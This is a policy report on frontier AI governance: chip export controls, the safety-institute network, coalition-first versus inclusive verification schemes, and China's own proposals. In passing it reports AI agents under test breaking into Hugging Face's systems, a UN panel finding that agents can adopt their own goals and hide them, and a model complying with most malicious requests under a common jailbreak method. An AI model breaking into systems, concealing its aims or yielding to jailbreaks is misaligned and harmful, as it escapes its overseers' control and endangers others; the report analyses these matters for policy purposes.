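# Can technology coalitions built against a rival later include it in safety verification? The historical record, and China and frontier AI

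## Who governs frontier AI today and what verification with China would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train these models on large numbers of specialised chips, and the United States and several of its allies restrict the sale to China of the best chips and the machines that make them. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. If, some years from now, the American and Chinese governments both came to fear what a larger model could do and agreed to limit the size of training runs, each would want to check that the other was complying. American inspectors would then be asking to count the same kind of chips in Chinese data centres that American law had tried to keep out of China.

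States have often formed coalitions to keep a technology from a rival, or to write rules for it without that rival, and have sometimes later wanted the same rival's cooperation on safety. In this report, a bloc is a coalition of either kind, and the rival is the state it stands against, either the Soviet Union (later Russia) or China. Frontier AI has one bloc of each kind. One uses chip controls to deny China something it wants, and the other, a network of government AI safety institutes, is working out how to test models without China's participation.

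### The chip controls

Export controls are national rules that require a licence to sell listed goods or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the controls that matter for AI. It released the first of the current series on October 7, 2022. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that rule covered advanced computing chips, equipment for making semiconductors, and goods meant for supercomputers. The rule targeted compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models.

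American export controls could not have worked alone, because some essential chipmaking machines come from other countries. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for advanced lithography systems, which print circuits onto silicon. In late January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the controls, though some officials preferred to call this an "understanding" rather than a deal, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Taiwan had already announced that it would support the American rule covering goods made abroad with US technology.

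American policy has since moved toward tighter controls and then toward looser ones. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a tiered worldwide licensing system and put controls on some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) then loosened the controls on Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip. Since January 2026 officials have judged applications to sell it to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The seller has to show, among other things, that the sale will not reduce supply for American customers and that an independent US laboratory has tested the chip.

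BIS tightened its controls again in November 2026. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Based on the H200's published speed, that is roughly 760 chips, a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips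 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will be passed on, unless the buyer is an American-owned company and the exporter meets reporting requirements.

Not all of America's allies welcome its push for tighter export controls. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allied countries had adopted comparable restrictions on chip-making equipment, and would require it to extend American controls to their equipment if they had not. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on November 26, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in emphasizing quarrels among the allies, but this one is real. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton,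 2026) had reported Dutch lobbying against the curbs in June, the same week that Sjoerdsma signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative launched in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI.

This bloc is loose, with a core of American regulation, an understanding with the main equipment makers, and a wider supply-chain pact whose members overlap with both. It has no consensus rule that would let a single member block a decision, and American officials loosened and then tightened their country's controls within one year by issuing their own regulations. China has also been building a coalition. Its World AI Cooperation Organisation had grown from 29 members to 38 by August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*).

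### The network of safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a publicly funded body that studies the risks of advanced AI, tests models, often before release, and writes guidance for developers. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments signed a statement of intent to link such institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

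The network's founding statement said its purpose was to speed up "the advancement of the science of AI safety", but was vague about the means. According to CSIS's summary in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), members might coordinate research, share information, develop best practices, and exchange or jointly build tests. CSIS also saw the network as a way to extend American leadership in AI governance.

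In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain would coordinate it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States stayed in the network. Its AI testing centre hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the centre, promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

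The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, after completing their first joint guidance document. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the document's advice to outside evaluators on how to set a test's aims and choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's best performance, and keep proper logs. Next, the members plan to cover AI agents, which act on their own over many steps.

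Calling this network a bloc stretches the word a little, because it denies nobody anything, its guidance is not binding, and its founding statement does not declare China a rival. But it fits the second half of the definition, since ten governments are settling how to measure frontier models without China, one of the few countries that build them. China's absence is not an oversight. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), written just before the first meeting, named China as the clearest case of a country that members might be reluctant to work with because they saw it as a rival, despite its importance to the subject.

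### Testing and verification

The network focuses on testing, which means running a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. For example, an institute might give a new model a series of hacking tasks to learn whether it could help a novice break into a company's computers. The developer usually wants to cooperate, or has at least agreed to. The main difficulty is scientific, because the test may not reliably predict what the model will do outside the laboratory.

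Verification means checking, without relying on another party's word, that it is keeping a commitment. The standard example for AI comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. In the example, two governments agree that nobody will carry out a training run above a certain size. Each declares its data centres, and inspectors visit them, count the chips, and set up cameras to make sure the declared chips do not leave. It is harder to establish that the chips in the building are not being used together for a forbidden run. The state being inspected has money, skilled engineers and possibly a motive to cheat.

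Testing and verification overlap at one point, where they are easy to confuse. Suppose a Chinese laboratory reports that its newest model failed every task related to biological weapons. That is a test result, and verification would mean checking that the laboratory tested that model and not a weaker one with the same name. Scher and Thiergart treat the authenticity of evaluations as a goal in its own right. A government could therefore join every testing exercise the network runs without anyone having verified anything about that government.

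Verifying limits on AI also requires more help from the other side than verification did in some earlier fields. Cold War arms control relied heavily on national technical means, the satellites, sensors and intelligence a state uses to check another without its assistance. Satellites could spot missile silos, for example. Scher and Thiergart expect secret data centres to be hard to find, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, and they would rather track chips from the factory onwards. They think simple physical inspections could begin at once if inspectors were given access, but most of the more sophisticated methods still needed years of research when they wrote.

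It is unclear how chip controls affect the prospects for verification. Scher and Thiergart make two arguments in their favour. The first is that controls concentrate compute in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part in a verification scheme. The second is that if controls and tight security preserved a long American lead, the United States might manage the dangers through domestic law, at least for a while, without an international agreement. But Adan and colleagues already counted China among the countries developing AI close to the frontier in late 2024, which makes the second argument a weak basis for planning.

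Export controls also create a black market, which makes a count of China's chips unreliable because smuggled chips are the least likely to appear in a Chinese declaration. American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that Commerce Department agents and Singapore police carried out on-site checks of the firm in 2025. These checks were a form of verification, but they took place in a friendly third country and were meant to enforce the embargo.

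### Three ways in

If inspection needs consent, the rival has to reach some arrangement with the states that have been shutting it out. It can do so in three ways, which would require very different things from the bloc.

Membership means a seat in the group and a share in its decisions. In the safety network, Chinese officials would sit with the other ten members and help write the guidance. Adan and colleagues proposed a milder arrangement with tiers, in which core members vote while associates and observers only join working groups. They suggested that particular Chinese researchers, university centres or technical organisations might join one of the lower tiers, which fall short of full membership because they carry no vote. Full membership would be stranger still in a bloc formed to deny technology to a rival, since the rival would help decide what to withhold from itself. If the group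 worked by consensus, the rival could also block any decision it disliked. CoCom, the committee through which Western states controlled exports to the Soviet Union and its allies, would have had this difficulty had it admitted any of them.

A state can instead declare that it will follow a group's rules without joining the group. This is called adherence. Governments have done it with supplier groups, which are informal groups of exporting states that agree on common control lists and guidelines, by announcing that they will apply the same list. In AI, Beijing might declare that Chinese evaluators will follow the network's guidance on how to run a test. The members give up nothing, because they still write the rules, and the outsider remains free to interpret them. The declaration does not provide for inspectors unless the parties negotiate for them separately.

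The remaining way is a parallel channel, meaning cooperation with the rival on one matter outside a bloc that continues unchanged. All chip controls, including licence requirements, would stay in force while American and Chinese specialists worked together on counting chips or securing model weights under a separate agreement. The two governments held talks on AI in 2026, and China has its own safety body that could supply the specialists. The obvious worry is leakage, since people who work together on a technology's safety may learn about the technology itself.

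None of the three automatically includes verification. A member may never receive an inspector, and judging by the safety network's published work, none of its ten members inspects another. A parallel channel may consist only of two delegations reading statements to each other. Any account of how a bloc treated its rival therefore has to treat entry and verification as separate questions.

### Four questions for the older cases

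The blocs of the past differ a great deal in subject, from machine tools to missile parts to rules of conduct for hackers. The same four questions can be asked of each:

1. What did the bloc deny to the rival, or what rules did it write without the rival?
2. Did the rival come in, and if so by membership, adherence or a parallel channel?
3. What had changed just before?
4. Did anyone verify anything?

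The third matters most for the argument over AI and is the easiest to skip. When a rival joins a group that formed against it a few years earlier, exclusion is only one possible explanation, though supporters of blocs can cite the case as evidence that it worked. In the meantime, the rival's government may have fallen, the rival may have built the forbidden technology itself, or an accident or foreign test may have frightened both sides. Any of these could have brought the rival in whether or not the bloc existed. The order of events can rule out some explanations, but it can't settle which one is right.

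As of December 2026, the bloc restricts China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment. China also has no seat in the network, so it has no say in how the network tests models. Licensed sales of H200 chips give China access to some compute again, but they don't bring it into the bloc. Neither side verifies the other's training.

Only a handful of past blocs are comparable, and they are not a random sample. They are the ones with good records, they mostly set the United States and its allies against the same two rivals, and several overlapped in time, so a single event such as the collapse of the Soviet Union affected more than one. Counting how many "succeeded" would therefore tell us very little. A single well-documented case can still show that something is possible, for instance that two hostile governments can let each other's scientists into a sensitive site while an embargo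 is in force. Blocs whose rival never asked to be included, and was never invited, leave fewer records, so the surviving evidence probably overstates how often rivals were let in.

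## The case for building a coalition of democracies first and admitting others later

The best-known advocate of keeping China out for now and letting it in later is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. He set out the plan in June 2026, in the fifth section of his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It would in effect merge the two existing blocs. Democracies would share chips and chip-making machines freely with one another, deny them to adversaries, and align their safety rules. Amodei wants those rules to resemble the ones Anthropic has proposed for the United States. Outside experts would have to test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks.

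Members would also get benefits such as help defending themselves against hostile AI and faster joint approval of drugs that AI helps discover. In return, they would have to reject the use of AI for mass repression. The coalition would start with democracies that need little persuading, then admit countries "less naturally aligned but prepared to meet the coalition's standards". Amodei writes that ideally the whole world would eventually join. Until then, members would try to make membership steadily more attractive than staying out.

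The urgency comes from Amodei's forecast that AI will become the main source of a country's power. He compares a nation three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Anyone who accepts that forecast will be reluctant to sell a rival the chips before discussing terms.

Amodei does not explain how members would check one another under his plan. He promises that each would keep "full authority over its own affairs", which is in tension with letting foreign inspectors count chips in its data centres.

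### Chips in return for inspection

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes making inspection a condition of entry, following the model of nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) may not export nuclear material to countries that fail to comply with the agency's safeguards.

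Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes an equivalent pair for AI. An International AI Agency would grow out of the network of safety institutes, agree on safeguards for frontier training, and eventually audit data centres. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that make the best chips would refuse to sell them in quantity to any state the agency had not found compliant. The agreement would start with a chip registry, which might need reports from only six companies. It would then add random audits of sellers, and later hardware that could confirm a chip's location. Members would cut off countries outside the agency only in the last phase.

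Belfield thinks this kind of bargain suits chips better than uranium equipment. Each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country can't avoid the bargain by stockpiling them.

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, also from 2024, has a similar outline but puts more weight on generosity. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Coalition members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home and sharing its benefits widely, especially with states that would otherwise miss out. They would also commit to acting together, for instance through export controls on chips, to stop non-members from undercutting these efforts.

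Belfield sees the case for including China in the proposed agency, since having all the main AI powers in one forum would make it harder for any of them to undercut the others on safety. But Belfield expects an agency of American allies, because hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to the chip controls, and Western fear of Chinese espionage make Chinese membership unlikely.

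Belfield defends the chips agreement as kinder to China than the 2024 export controls, because it would offer a way to loosen them once China had given verifiable assurances. But the body judging those assurances would consist of American allies. China would have to follow the agency's rules and admit its inspectors without having a seat in it, and few large states are keen to accept such terms.

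Belfield also proposes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train the largest models together, with agreements with adversaries coming last. Belfield would exclude China from the project because of the risk of theft, but thinks the project could still reassure Beijing. A president planning a surprise attack with advanced AI would have to persuade several governments and companies to take part and keep the plan secret. The partners would also have to tell one another when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much compute it would use, and they could share some of this with China, along with redacted test results. The project might eventually receive inspectors, much as American and Russian nuclear forces did under the START treaties.

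The reassurance depends on allies being able to object. But Belfield also expects the US government to make the decisions and only consult the other partners, so Chinese planners might reasonably doubt that Canada or the Netherlands could block a US decision.

### Why the order of entry matters

The economist James Buchanan's theory of clubs (1965) explains why members would accept the coalition's safety rules. A club shares a good, such as a swimming pool, among its members and withholds it from everyone else. A country benefits when its neighbours test their models carefully, whether or not it tests its own, so each is tempted to leave the testing to others. Tying the rules to chips gives members something that a free-rider can't get. Chips fit the theory imperfectly, because a chip that goes to a new member is no longer available to an old one. The American conditions on H200 sales already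 reflect this.

The case for admitting members in sequence comes from *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom. The paper uses a formal model to show that the order of entry can soften the trade-off between how broad an international group is and how demanding it is. Many people had assumed that a group could not be both broad and demanding, since every reluctant member lowers the common standard.

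A hypothetical example shows how starting with a small group can produce deeper cooperation. Suppose each state has a preferred level of cooperation between 0 (none) and 10, and dislikes other levels more the further they are from it. Two keen states prefer 8 and three lukewarm ones prefer 5. If all five meet at the start and decide by majority, they settle on 5. If the two keen states found the group alone, they choose 8. Each lukewarm state must then choose between 8 and 0, and it joins because 8 is closer to 5. As long as changing the standard takes four votes out of five, the founders can keep it at 8.

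Supporters of a democratic coalition can point to evidence suggesting that admitting China would lower the safety standard. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites tests by the US government's AI testing centre, in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards. The American comparison models complied with 8%. Only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. Anthropic competes with these companies, but the 94% figure comes from the government centre.

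Still, the method would not bring in every state. With the same made-up numbers, a state that preferred 3 would stay out, because 3 is closer to 0 than to 8, and the founders would have to lower the standard or do without that state. A more serious limit is that the model's founders want more members and have nothing to gain from a latecomer's absence, so the model is a better guide to whether Brazil or Malaysia would join in a second round than to what would happen with China.

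### When joining pays

A rival will join if the value of access, minus the burden of compliance, exceeds what it could achieve without the coalition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI industry built on unrestricted chips would be worth 100 to the rival. Accepting inspectors, making disclosures and giving up whatever domestic practices the coalition forbids would reduce that by 30. With only home-made and smuggled chips, the rival could build an industry worth 40. Joining leaves it with 70 and staying out leaves it with 40, so it joins.

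If the rival's own chip factories improve until staying out is worth 80, and joining still yields 70, the rival stays out. A coalition that spends years getting organised before offering membership could therefore lose its best inducement. But if the coalition's chips improve faster than the rival's, access becomes more valuable and waiting does no harm.

The evidence on China is mixed. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's 2026 output at 4% of Nvidia's, measured in total processing performance, and forecasts 2% for 2027. On those figures, the gap is widening and the coalition can wait. But chips matter to China for the models they produce, and Anthropic estimated in May that American models were only "several months" ahead. It says the gap is small because Chinese laboratories rely on smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger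 model's answers.

Recent American policies affect China's outside option in opposite ways. The November rule on foreign data centres should make it worse, if officials can enforce the rule. Licensed H200 sales make it better, because Chinese buyers get those chips without their government accepting any safeguard. Cheaper training methods would improve it further, and Belfield admits that the whole scheme would be much less compelling if big algorithmic advances reduced the need for compute.

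### A lead for its own sake

Some defenders of the coalition think it is worth having even if China never joins. Amodei argues in his June essay that if universal membership proves impossible, the coalition would still leave democracies best placed to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments.

Anthropic had made the argument at greater length a month before, writing that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes in the chip controls and stopping distillation. In its favourable scenario for 2028, American laboratories have abilities that China will not reach until 2029 or 2030, and democracies write the rules in the meantime. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, had called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closed the gap.

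Anthropic argues, plausibly, that a close race pushes companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly. It also argues that safety talks with China go best when America is far ahead, because the lead gives Washington leverage, but it offers no example of a rival that became easier to deal with as it fell further behind.

A former researcher on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team raised another problem in *Contain and verify*, an essay on how the competition might end. Building a powerful system first would settle little if China could still build one later. A Chinese system that could disrupt American nuclear command even a small percentage of the time would be dangerous however good the American system was. Washington would need to know that China had stopped trying to build one, and the methods for confirming that are badly understudied. The researcher suspected that getting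 China to yield might take a truly dominant lead. Containment would therefore also require inspectors, in a country to which it had offered nothing.

In his autumn essays, Amodei proposes another use for the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues that companies should slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can keep up. The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on common limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". The evaluators are meant to make it possible to check any promise to slow down. That may satisfy Washington, but Beijing would be relying on the word of evaluators that American companies had let in.

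Amodei wrote that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over China, in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile commentary. An eight-month lead would allow at most eight months of extra caution. This limit gives chip controls a safety purpose they lacked in the June essay, since a longer lead allows a longer slowdown. It also makes a deal more valuable, because the limit would no longer apply if China verifiably slowed down as well.

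China's position in the plan had shifted too. In June, China could join by meeting the coalition's standards and would get chips in return. By September, coordination could begin while China remained outside, and Amodei was asking Washington not to sell it powerful chips or chip-making equipment. In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei kept both positions, arguing that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Amodei also welcomed a planned hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents and rejected a general pause, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. China would cooperate through a separate channel and would no longer get chips in return.

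### Whether China could believe the offer

In the first official response, China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, quoted three researchers who expanded on the criticism. Two of them made factually correct points, though neither is a neutral judge. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said that Amodei accepts that slowing AI will eventually require China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

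A Chinese government that wanted the chips would still have to judge whether the coalition would deliver them. If the coalition in the invented example could back out after the rival has borne the compliance cost, the rival would be left with only its outside option. Joining is then worthwhile only if the probability of delivery is greater than the compliance cost divided by the difference in value between access and the outside option.

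| Rival's situation | Access | Compliance | Outside option | Chance of delivery needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak chip industry | 100 | 30 | 40 | above 50% |
| Improving chip industry | 100 | 30 | 60 | above 75% |
| Strong chip industry | 100 | 30 | 80 | joining never pays |
| Strong chip industry, lighter terms | 100 | 10 | 80 | above 50% |

As the rival's own supply improves, it needs more confidence that the coalition will keep its word before agreeing to inspections, until no amount of confidence is enough. US reversals on chip controls since January 2025 do not inspire much confidence. Washington can also withdraw a licence quickly, while China can't make a data centre's location secret again after showing it to inspectors.

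The harder version of the argument makes this worse. If a lead of 12 to 24 months is as valuable as Anthropic believes, admitting China means giving much of it away, so the coalition would have a reason to find a new objection each time Beijing met a condition. Chinese officials can read the June essay, where the invitation and the fallback of containment appear in the same paragraph. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, adds that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it had little time left to act, and cites a 2025 warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or American AI projects before the advantage became permanent.

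Anthropic's own paper describes how the Chinese Communist Party uses AI to censor speech and to watch ethnic minorities in Xinjiang. To meet the condition on repression, the party would have to give up tools it uses to hold power and let foreign governments decide whether it had done so. It might refuse no matter how many chips it was offered. Russia joined CoCom's successor only after the Soviet state that CoCom opposed had ceased to exist.

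Parts of this can be fixed. Because chips go out of date, the coalition could deliver them in instalments, each after an inspection, so that either side could stop without losing much if the other cheated. It could also sell chips on safety conditions alone and leave repression out of the bargain, as in the last row of the table. Amodei has not proposed this, and a coalition whose founders fear what the Chinese government would do with better surveillance would probably drop the condition on repression last.

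## The case for including rivals from the start

Amodei's plan leaves inspection of rivals until last. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an essay for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) agrees with him that governments should be able to keep dangerous models off the market, but argues that a closed group of states can't manage the dangers Amodei lists. An engineered virus or an AI system that had escaped control would harm both members and outsiders.

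Ryan thinks a serious system for managing such risks needs both verification and legitimacy. Verifiers need to see the places where the risks are, but a coalition can see mainly into friendly countries. For the system to be legitimate, the states expected to follow its rules must have had some part in writing them.

The point about verification is hard to dispute, and it applies to the United States as much as to China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites UN figures that put the US share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and China's at about 15%. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other governments, such as China's and Brazil's, therefore have reason to want inspectors at AI companies in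 California, which Amodei's coalition would not give them.

Ryan proposes four steps. The UN General Assembly would open a process on verifying frontier AI before the next big jump in capability. States most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. Designers would draw on arms control to build checks that work between governments that distrust each other. A body with broader support than any single coalition would have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, if necessary, restrict them. Ryan's model is the nuclear system of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA inspections, whose founders designed it for rivals as well as friends.

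Ryan also raises a serious counter-argument. Negotiators spent a decade on a protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and in 2001 the United States rejected the draft and left the negotiations. Ryan answers that if verification is hard to design, governments should start early. That is sensible, but the episode weakens the case for including rivals from the start more than Ryan allows, because the United States had a full share in writing the rules and still refused the inspections.

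### Starting with the two leading powers

Ryan would include everyone at once. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would start with the United States and China. Their draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is meant to stop anyone, possibly for decades, from building AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, because they think such AI could wipe out humanity.

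The draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, or arithmetic steps. That is less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model, so companies in both countries would have to stop training models at a scale they had already reached. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. Owners would have 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities.

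These limits work together because sixteen H100s, which take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, would need about two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore break the rules only very slowly. The treaty would still require much closer tracking than American export controls do. The November rule on foreign data centres applies only from roughly 760 chips of the same rated speed, nearly 50 times as many.

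Counting chips would not be enough, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the cap in three years would match one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations today. The draft therefore also restricts research on training methods. Governments would check compliance through whistleblowers, intelligence work and interviews with researchers, which seems much less reliable than counting chips.

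Scher and colleagues think a smaller group would fail quickly. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next competitor would probably arrive within a couple of years. Under their plan, the two powers would therefore offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions if those offers failed. States that stayed out would lose access to AI chips.

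So the draft also creates a bloc, but one that includes China and subjects holdouts to the kind of controls China faces now. The treaty's executive council would start with two members, the United States and China, which could add others. India or France would have to accept inspections under rules that Washington and Beijing controlled. By Ryan's test of legitimacy, that is hardly better than Amodei's coalition.

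### What China has asked for

China's published proposals resemble neither plan. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country" and objected to "overstretching" national security, according to *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (Michigan Public, 2026). A year earlier, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Digital Watch, 2025) called AI an "international public good", which makes chip controls seem harmful to everyone.

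The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026) gives the United Nations the central role in global governance. It calls for leading AI companies to equip their models with guardrails, for AI to remain under human control, and for worldwide emergency response mechanisms. It does not mention inspections.

China has also founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, launched in Shanghai that month. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the founding treaty covers only civilian AI. The organisation's functions include matching supply with demand among members, building their capacity, coordinating rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development, but not testing or inspection. Any state can apply without meeting conditions, so the United States could join and take on little beyond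 a membership fee. If members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote decides, so no member, including China, has a formal veto.

In November China became the first member to approve the treaty, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and it will take effect after two more ratifications. Speakers at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues called it more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) describes it as operating outside the UN system, which fits awkwardly with China's support for the UN.

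China has a different body for talks with the safety institutes: the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main job was to represent China abroad. Some of its member institutions evaluate models, but the association did not appear to be set up to do so itself. If the safety network had admitted China at that point, China's delegates would have had no testing agency like Britain's behind them.

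### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies by consensus, a scientific panel and an annual dialogue among governments. The UN describes the dialogue as open to all member states.

The UN scientific panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They are not allowed to cover military uses or tell governments what to do. Their preliminary report, released on July 1, 2026, warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

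In September the panel published an assessment of the Hugging Face break-in, summarised in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It found that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control AI agents, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they are doing. The panel, whose members are appointed by the whole General Assembly, had criticised the safety of an American company's systems less than seven months after its first meeting. But the accident had already come to light, and assessing it was much easier than finding a violation that a government wants to hide.

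The UN dialogue has moved more slowly. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first session in Geneva in July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about adoption and economic growth. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups chose safety.

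The session's co-chairs wrote in their summary that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) says the next session will be in New York in May 2027, and that its co-chairs must also hold negotiations to agree on "common understandings". The centre, which is at New York University, had proposed in January that the first two sessions produce a global framework for evaluating frontier AI. That would have been a start on Ryan's programme, but in November the co-chairs still had to choose the second session's themes.

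### Do founders accept more than latecomers?

The case for early inclusion depends on the claim that states accept more intrusive checks under rules they helped to write than under rules they are asked to join later. Ryan asserts something close to this without offering evidence, but there are decent reasons to expect it. A founder can negotiate inspections that avoid the secrets it most wants to protect. It also inspects others from the day they start inspecting it, whereas a latecomer has to open its data centres to members who settled the rules without it. A founder's leaders can also present the treaty at home as their own work.

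In the earlier example with invented numbers, a rival with a strong chip industry stayed out when the burden of compliance was 30 but could gain by joining when it was 10. Helping to write the rules might lower the burden that far. But this supports the claim only if the burden falls because the rival minds the same inspections less, not because it has negotiated weaker ones.

The historical evidence is mixed. Washington and Moscow wrote the START I nuclear arms treaty together, and hundreds of on-site inspections followed in its first few years. Rivals can therefore accept intrusive checks they designed jointly, but nobody tested whether Moscow would have accepted the same checks in a treaty written without it. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but still admits IAEA inspectors. However, Taiwan relies on American protection and China does not, so Taiwan's example is weak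 evidence of what Beijing would accept as an outsider.

Supporters of early inclusion also claim that exclusion leads a rival to build its own institutions. The timing is consistent with this, since China proposed its organisation in July 2025, after the chip controls and the safety network were in place. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further, arguing that American policy on China has blocked progress towards an international safety regime. Inclusion seems to have done some good. Singer and colleagues credit Chinese experts' presence at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain with helping to make AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China.

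But exclusion can't be the whole explanation. China has a seat in the UN dialogue on the same terms as everyone else, and it still founded a separate organisation. It also launched a body for safety talks at the Paris summit in February 2025, despite more than two years of chip controls. Countries have not split neatly between the competing institutions either. Kenya belongs to the safety network and signed China's treaty, and Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and China's organisation in July.

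### Delay, dilution, vetoes and espionage

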